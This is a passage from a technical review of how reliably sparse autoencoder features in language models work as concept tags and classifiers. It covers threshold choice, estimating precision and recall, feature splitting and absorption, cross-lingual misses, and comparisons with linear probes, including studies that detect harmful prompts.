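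A label may also fail when users apply the feature to a different kind of data. In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues used features trained on text to describe images. At one layer, a feature described as "terms related to cloud computing and infrastructure" appeared on 89 of 100 images of clouds. The feature was useful for recognising the images, but its label would have been wrong.

### Thresholds tuned on labelled data

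If labelled examples are available, the user can try many thresholds and keep the best. Choi and Lim (2025) did this for image features in *ConceptScope*. They trained a ReLU autoencoder on CLIP's representations of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into classes. CLIP divides an image into patches, which serve as its tokens, and they averaged each feature's activation over the patches. Every image has the same number of patches, so differences in length don't affect the average. But a feature's average is much lower when its object covers 2 of 256 patches than when the object fills the image.

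For each attribute in six labelled datasets, Choi and Lim chose the feature with the largest area under the precision-recall curve on training images. They then used the threshold with the best F1. For comparison, they used a language model to check whether a caption generated by LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images, implied the attribute.

| Attributes | F1, feature | Area under precision-recall curve, feature | F1, captions |
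|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

For many visual concepts, a single feature can therefore work fairly well as a detector once someone has found the right feature and threshold. A user who starts from an automatically written label may do worse, because Choi and Lim selected features by their performance on labelled images, not by their descriptions. The scores also depend on how common each attribute is in its dataset.

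In the same study, Choi and Lim also tested the strictest end of the range. They looked for attributes that often accompany a class without defining it, such as the background behind a bird, and counted how many of the ten test images with the highest activations contained the attribute. All of them did on two datasets, but only 73% to 74% did on three versions of a third, NICO++. Raising the threshold further could hardly have helped on NICO++, because these images already had the highest activations. Some of the errors may come from choosing the wrong feature.

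### The strongest activations as evidence

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tests how high to set the threshold when one strong token is enough to tag a document or an image. It mostly uses concept vectors, directions that researchers find from labelled examples instead of with an autoencoder. A token's score is its dot product with the direction. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens without it.

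For each concept, the researchers took the maximum score over all tokens and chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. They compared this with the mean and several other pooling rules, each with its own tuned threshold. They repeated the comparison with autoencoder features, choosing the best-performing feature for each concept. The scores below are F1. The first three datasets contain images and the last three text.

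| Dataset | Concept vectors, maximum | Concept vectors, mean | Autoencoder features, maximum | Autoencoder features, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.578 | 0.579 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.479 | 0.485 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.668 | 0.670 |
| PERSUADE | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.428 | 0.417 |
| El Capitan | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| GoEmotions | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.389 | 0.386 |

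The maximum is clearly better than the mean for concept vectors, but the two are practically equal for autoencoder features. The two halves of the table use different language models and layers, so the table does not show that concept vectors detect concepts better than autoencoder features in general.

Goldberg and colleagues looked for the best threshold by varying the share of tokens labelled with the concept that exceeded it. For most concept vectors, F1 was highest when this share was 5% to 10%. Lower thresholds captured more of the labelled tokens but also too many others. A fixed share of 10% beat the strongest alternative method on seven of eight datasets, so the exact value may not matter much.

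A threshold that misses 90% of the tokens about a concept can still tag most of the documents that discuss it. If a document has 20 such tokens and each has an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, the document has an 88% chance of being tagged. With only two such tokens, the chance is 19%. A strict threshold therefore works best for concepts that take up much of a document, and it can miss brief mentions.

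For autoencoder features, F1 was similar whatever share of the tokens exceeded the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty causes this by removing weak activations and shrinking strong ones, which leaves less contrast between strong and moderate activations. So a user probably can't improve F1 for such a feature just by keeping its top 5% or 10% of activations.

Precision and recall can change a lot between thresholds even when F1 barely changes. A tag with 80% precision and 45% recall has the same F1, 0.58, as one with 45% precision and 80% recall. Someone who needs groups with few false positives would strongly prefer the first, so precision and recall are worth measuring separately.

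### Grouping and filtering training data

Researchers also use features to divide up the data that trains or tests a model. The best threshold then depends on whether they want to collect the concept or remove it. In the invented corpus of a million documents, removing every flagged document would have these effects:

| Threshold | Documents removed | Removed without the concept | Concept documents left | Base rate afterwards |
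|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 58,500 | 49,500 | 1,000 | 0.11% |
| Middle | 11,950 | 4,950 | 3,000 | 0.30% |
| High | 4,198 | 198 | 6,000 | 0.60% |

The low threshold would produce a poor collection of documents about the concept, since 85% of the documents it tags are about something else. It may be the best of the three for filtering the concept out, however, because it removes 90% of the documents about the concept. It also removes 5% of the other documents, which a developer with plenty of data might accept.

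A low-precision tag also weakens comparisons between groups. Suppose a researcher compares the average length of flagged and unflagged documents to see whether documents about the concept are longer. If a share p of the flagged documents and a share u of the unflagged ones contain the concept, then

measured difference = (p − u) × real difference

At the middle threshold, the researcher would measure only 58% of the real difference, and at the low threshold, 15%. These figures assume that wrongly flagged documents resemble other documents without the concept, and that missed documents resemble correctly flagged ones.

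To group test images by feature, Choi and Lim counted an image as high in a concept if its activation exceeded the average over the training images of the same class. They made four groups from one concept that defines the class and one that only accompanies it, then tested 34 image classifiers on each group. Accuracy was highest where both concepts were high and lowest where both were low. This suggests that the groups differ meaningfully, but it does not measure how many images were in the wrong group.

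The average activation is a strict threshold for common concepts and a lax one for rare concepts. Suppose a beach appears in 75% of a class's images, with activations spread evenly from 5 to 15, and the feature is off on the rest. The average is 7.5, so a quarter of the beach images count as low. Suppose instead that the beach appears in only 10% of the images, and the others have weak activations spread evenly from 0 to 3. The average falls to 2.35. All the beach images then count as high, but so do many others, so precision is only 34%.

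De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, combined a stricter rule with a check of the images. For each feature, they selected up to 500 images above the 95th percentile of its non-zero activations. If there were too few, they took the 500 strongest, or every active image if there were fewer than 500. For a feature active on 2,000 images, this lowers the threshold to the 75th percentile.

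De Santis and colleagues added an equal number of images on which the feature was off, half of them random and half the ones most similar to the active images. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each image contained the named concept, using the 25 images that activated the feature most strongly as a reference. The researchers regard a feature's name only as a hypothesis, so they trained a new layer to predict these judgements instead of using the feature's activations directly.

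The share of active images that pass this check is only a rough estimate of the label's precision above the threshold, because the researchers balanced the images across classes, which can change the mix of images. The inactive images are less useful for estimating recall, because the researchers chose half of them to resemble the active ones, which would make missed examples seem more common than they are.

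### Estimating precision and recall from bands

A user can estimate precision and recall at several thresholds from one set of labelled documents:

1. Choose a pooling rule and write down what counts as a match for the label.
2. Score every document and divide the scores into bands, including a band for documents below the lowest threshold under consideration.
3. Draw a random sample from each band.
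4. Mix the samples and label them without looking at the activations.
5. Multiply the share of matches in each band by the number of documents in that band.
6. For each candidate threshold, add up the estimated matches above it. Divide by the number of documents above the threshold to get precision, and by the estimated matches in the whole corpus to get recall.

Here is a possible result for the invented corpus, with 200 labelled documents from each band:

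| Band | Documents | Matches in sample | Estimated matches | Actual matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 4,198 | 191 of 200 | 4,009 | 4,000 |
| Middle to high | 7,752 | 77 of 200 | 2,985 | 3,000 |
| Low to middle | 46,550 | 9 of 200 | 2,095 | 2,000 |
| Below the low threshold | 941,500 | 0 of 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

At the middle threshold, the estimated precision is (4,009 + 2,985) / 11,950, or 59%, with a standard error of about 2 points. At the low threshold, it is 16%, close to the true 15%.

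Multiplying by band size is essential because, as with activation intervals, equal samples give the small top bands too much weight. If the user pooled the 600 labels above the low threshold, 277 would be matches, giving an estimated precision of 46%, about three times too high.

Recall is much harder to estimate. The sample from the band below the low threshold contains no matches, so the estimated recall at the middle threshold is 77%, although the true value is 70%. The band holds 1,000 matches, but a sample of 200 documents from it would contain none about 81% of the time. Given such a sample, the 95% upper limit for the share of the band's documents that match is about 1.5%, or roughly 14,000 documents. If the band contained that many matches, recall would be only 30%.

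A single match in the sample would stand for about 4,700 documents and reduce the estimated recall from 77% to 51%. With 5,000 labels in this band, the user could expect about five matches, and uncertainty about the band would contribute a standard error of about 3 percentage points to the recall estimate. A fixed number of labels gives the most accurate estimate of total matches when about two thirds of them are in the lowest band.

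Searching with another method can reduce the labeling work. Suppose a keyword search finds 10,000 documents below the low threshold, including 800 of the 1,000 missed matches. A random sample of 200 of these documents would contain about 16 matches, giving an estimate of 800 with a standard error of about 190. The other 200 missed matches remain hard to count because they are among 931,500 documents that the search did not find. Even if 1,000 labeled documents from that group included no matches, the upper limit on the number of matches in the group would be about 2,800.

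Labelling errors can affect the recall estimate more than sample size does. Suppose a language model labels the lowest band and wrongly marks 0.5% of the documents without the concept as matches. Even with a very large sample, the user would estimate about 5,700 matches in this band instead of 1,000, and recall at the middle threshold would appear to be 48%. The user can correct most of this error by checking only the documents the model marked as matches, but also needs to check some of the documents it rejected to find matches it missed.

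The user should set aside some labels when choosing a threshold and then test the threshold on them, as with an explanation chosen for its score. A new corpus also needs a new labeled sample.

It helps to put documents with an activation of exactly zero in their own band. If most of the missed documents have weak activations, a lower threshold can recover them with some loss of precision. If the feature is off on most of them, no threshold will recover them, and the user needs another feature or a classifier trained on labelled text.

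## Examples of a concept that no threshold recovers

Even at a threshold of zero, the hypothetical suspension bridge feature misses a quarter of the documents that discuss suspension bridges. This can happen because the dictionary splits the concept among several features, because a more specific feature activates in its place on some examples, or because the label is broader than what the feature responds to.

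### Splitting

A large dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* by looking at the first letter of words, which a computer can easily check. They mostly used Gemma 2 2B and publicly available dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. In one dictionary, they found a feature for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for those that start with capital "L". If either feature is used alone as a label for "starts with L", it misses the other's tokens at any threshold.

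To find such splits, they trained a classifier on the single feature that best predicted a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. A second feature clearly helped for "L" but made little difference for "N". Splits were more common in dictionaries with fewer active features per token.

A split like this does little harm if the user knows about it, because each feature has a clear label and the two together cover the concept.

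### Absorption

Another feature in these dictionaries looked like a detector for tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most such tokens but off on "short", where a different feature that responds to variants of that word was active. The model had the first-letter information, because it could spell the word and a linear probe could read the letter from the token's activation vector. A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on activation vectors with known answers.

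The direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the model's vector.

Chanin and colleagues then set features to zero and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Zeroing the "short" feature had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. When they removed the probe's direction from the feature before zeroing it, the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a feature that isn't labeled as a first-letter feature. They call this feature absorption.

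The sparsity penalty makes absorption cheaper than the arrangement a user would expect. Suppose a general concept adds a vector u to the activation vector, and a specific concept adds v. Both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. The autoencoder can represent a token with both concepts in two ways:

| Arrangement | Directions of the two features | Activations | Sum of activations | Active features |
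|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | u and v | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | u and (u + v)/√2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the token exactly, but the absorbed one has a lower penalty, whether the penalty depends on the sum of activations or the number of active features. The encoder can switch the general feature off by using the weights u − v, whose dot product is 1 with u and 0 with u + v.

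Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data of this kind. The general concept was present in 25% of examples and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The autoencoder learned the absorbed arrangement, so the general feature was active only on the 20% of examples that had the general concept without the specific one. As a tag for the general concept, it would have perfect precision and 80% recall, and lowering the threshold would not raise the recall. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned a separate feature for each.

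In real dictionaries, absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Chanin and colleagues found it in every dictionary they tested, including TopK dictionaries for a second model. They probably undercounted it, because they counted a token only if the main features were completely off and one other feature had a much larger effect than the rest.

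First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with few active features per token, and the reverse in dictionaries with many. No dictionary matched the linear probe's F1. These results are from 2024, and Smith and colleagues have since described Matryoshka autoencoders as substantial progress on absorption.

### A label broader than the feature

A feature can also respond reliably to one form of a concept while its label names the whole concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". It almost perfectly separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from those without it, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.99. After they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5.

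They then translated "living room" into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was off on the French one. "The English phrase 'living room'" would be a more accurate label, but a user looking for French documents about living rooms would need another feature, if the dictionary has one.

### Missing texts like the feature's own examples

To measure how common gaps are, researchers need texts that should activate a feature. If they write these texts from the feature's label, they cannot tell whether a miss comes from the feature or from a poor label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) avoids this problem by producing the texts without the label.

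For each feature, they collected the 10 short passages that activated it most strongly and five more drawn with a preference for high activations. GPT-4.1-mini read these passages and wrote 10 new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically written description of the feature to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

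When the test was applied to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well, but some with good labels did not. Of 1,347 features whose explanations scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. Chance is unlikely to explain this, even with only 10 texts per feature. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 90% and the texts were independent, we would expect only about two of the 1,347 to score 50% or less.

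To check whether the new texts were simply poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked human judges to compare 102 texts with a feature's activating passages, without telling them where each text came from. The judges rated 79% of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated.

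Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the share of similar texts that a feature missed roughly doubled. The trend also held for smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including Matryoshka autoencoders, so progress on absorption has not removed the problem. At a given size, dictionaries with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

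These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and any that often failed to activate once they shortened its passages to about 21 tokens. These two criteria removed 51% of the features from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% from the largest ones. The results therefore omit most rare features, which are often the ones a user wants as tags.

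High sensitivity also does not guarantee high recall for the label. The living room feature might score close to 100%, because a language model shown only English passages will probably write English ones. A feature for lowercase "l" could score as high. The test can detect a feature that skips "short" among words that start with "S", but not a label that is broader than its feature.

### One sentence in two scripts

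Serbian is a good test of whether a feature responds to the same subject in different forms, because Serbian speakers write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A computer can convert text from one alphabet to the other without changing a word. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts.

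The study selected features of Gemma-3-27B that were active on both the English original of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. It kept those whose labels described a subject, such as "Olympic athletes", instead of a script or a grammatical form. It then checked whether the same features were active on other versions of the sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which they were off:

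| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The features were off in 77% to 96% of cases on unrelated sentences, so they responded to something in the content. But at layer 53, they missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as reworded English ones. The "Olympic athletes" feature was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

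The comparison with English exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the study chose features that were already active on the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem. At layer 16 their miss rates were almost equal, but at layer 53 the rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin (confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The study suggests training data may be the cause. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages in a large public crawl, and most Serbian text online is in the Latin script.

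The author read 60 of these misses and found the labelled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. Those are real losses of recall. In the rest, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for some reason that its label did not describe, so a better label might account for them.

We also can't tell from the figures how many Serbian documents a tagger would miss. The study recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, but a tagger that uses the maximum activation could pick up the athlete's name earlier in the sentence. Some misses may also have pre-activations just below the built-in JumpReLU threshold, and a user could recover those.

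### Combining several features

If one feature covers only part of a concept, a user can tag every document that activates any of several features. This never lowers recall, but it includes every feature's false positives.

Suppose the user sets the threshold of the suspension bridge feature at 2 and adds two other features. A "Golden Gate Bridge" feature flags 100 documents not yet tagged, 80 of them about suspension bridges. A "steel cables" feature then flags 300 more, 40 of them about suspension bridges.

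| Rule | Flagged | True positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension bridges, t = 0 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 75% | 0.43 |
| Suspension bridges, t = 2 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 49% | 0.56 |
| The same, or Golden Gate Bridge | 400 | 275 | 69% | 69% | 0.69 |
| The same, or steel cables | 700 | 315 | 45% | 79% | 0.57 |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature improves both precision and recall, because 80% of the documents it adds are correct. With the steel cables feature, recall exceeds the 75% that the first feature could reach alone, but only 13% of the documents it adds are correct, so F1 falls.

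False positives become a serious problem when a concept is spread over many features. Suppose a union of 50 features flags 90% of the documents about a concept with a base rate of 1%. If each feature also wrongly flags a different 0.02% of the other documents, together they wrongly flag 1% of them, and precision is only 48%. Absorbing features may have higher precision, because every correct activation of the "short" feature is also a correct example of "starts with S".

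Finding the right features is harder. Someone searching the labels would not connect "short" with first letters, and the direction of the "short" feature had low similarity to the probe's. Labels can also make useful features hard to find. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They needed labelled examples to find it, because they measured how well each feature separated those examples.

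### Classifiers trained on labelled data

With labelled examples, the user can let a classifier decide how to combine the features. Logistic regression adds up the activations, each multiplied by a weight β_i, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(concept present) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_0 + β_1 f_1 + β_2 f_2 + …)))

Unlike a union of features, a linear classifier trained on feature activations can count a feature as evidence against the concept by giving it a negative weight. The user can also train the same kind of classifier directly on the model's activation vector, without the autoencoder, which gives a linear probe.

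Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on dictionary features with classifiers built on the model's own activations. They tested both on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. The feature classifiers used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The activation classifiers used logistic regression and four other methods.

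They chose the best method for each task on validation data, then tested whether adding feature classifiers to the options improved results on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, a feature classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

Features gave no benefit on average with as few as two training examples or with classes as unequal as 5% and 95%, although the researchers had expected them to help more under difficult conditions. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, features did no better when up to half the training labels were wrong. They often did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language.

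The choice of baseline can make features look better than they are. Features beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when features could use their maximum activation over all tokens but the baseline still used only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. They point out that the favourable results of Gallifant and colleagues, described earlier, also came from comparing features on many tokens with probes on a single token.

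Anthropic's earlier results were more positive. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They described the work as preliminary. On test prompts written by a language model, classifiers that used the features' maximum activations did about as well as classifiers that used the model's own activations, or slightly better. For Claude 3 Sonnet, classifiers that used the model's own activations did slightly better on prompts written by people.

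Features had their largest advantage on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the feature classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the model's own activations. The dictionary's training data included a large share of biology text, so an ordinary dictionary might not do as well. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that the study covered only one task and that its way of combining the model's own activations across tokens is a weak baseline.

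Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features help a classifier recognise harmful requests unlike those in its training data. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single feature could not fit the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted it but did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected a small set of meaningful features to transfer better.

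Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Part of the problem may be that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original vector, its AUC on the new prompts was 0.048 lower with the original autoencoder and 0.039 lower with one adapted to chat. Choosing better features or thresholds might not recover all of that information. Smith and colleagues also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

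More recent studies have not reversed these results. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the 113-task test with a new training objective for the autoencoder and found no improvement for classifiers with one, two or five features, but it compared only one pair of dictionaries, both for the small model Pythia-160M. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoder features consistently beat ordinary neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases, although the neurons' average AUC of 0.988 on those tasks left little room for improvement.

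A feature can still reduce the work of collecting labelled examples. If 0.4% of documents discuss suspension bridges, a user would have to read about 10,000 random documents to find 40 of them. The user would have to read only about 62 documents if they were drawn from those on which the invented feature exceeds 2. But a classifier trained only on these examples might miss the same kinds of documents that the feature misses, so some of the examples should come from another source, such as a keyword search.

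### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

A linear probe is trained on labels for a chosen concept, while an autoencoder learns its features without labels. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example of this difference outside language. A probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the study's tests for that task. The paper describes the purpose of features as isolating information that researchers can then identify and test, so it does not count this result as a failure of the autoencoder.

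Low recall matters less when the goal is to find unexpected content in a dataset. A feature that is active on only a fifth of the relevant documents can still reveal that content if its strong activations have a clear meaning.

Several of the classifier studies found problems in their own data this way. In the Anthropic study, Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier relied on a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a required word count. The feature was active on 10% to 15% of prompts in three of the artificial datasets, mostly harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat such instructions as a sign of harmlessness. Smith and colleagues found that a question mark feature separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the formatting differences they found before the final comparison,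 which probably also helped the linear probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues examined CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, using a feature that activates on ungrammatical sentences. Many sentences that activated the feature but were labelled grammatical contained errors. The researchers then had three language models label 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than either a logistic regression or a classifier with 128 features, both of which were trained on the faulty labels.

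The same researchers could also find these problems without an autoencoder. A logistic regression trained on CoLA also pointed to mislabelled sentences. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a punctuation feature helped them notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They found the same clue by running a logistic regression over ordinary text and reading the highest-scoring passages. But such a classifier gives only one direction for each set of labels, and that direction may mix several patterns. A dictionary offers many features that a researcher can inspect separately, and public collections of labelled features let researchers start this kind of search quickly. Smith and colleagues were not sure that they would have noticed the question marks with only linear probes.
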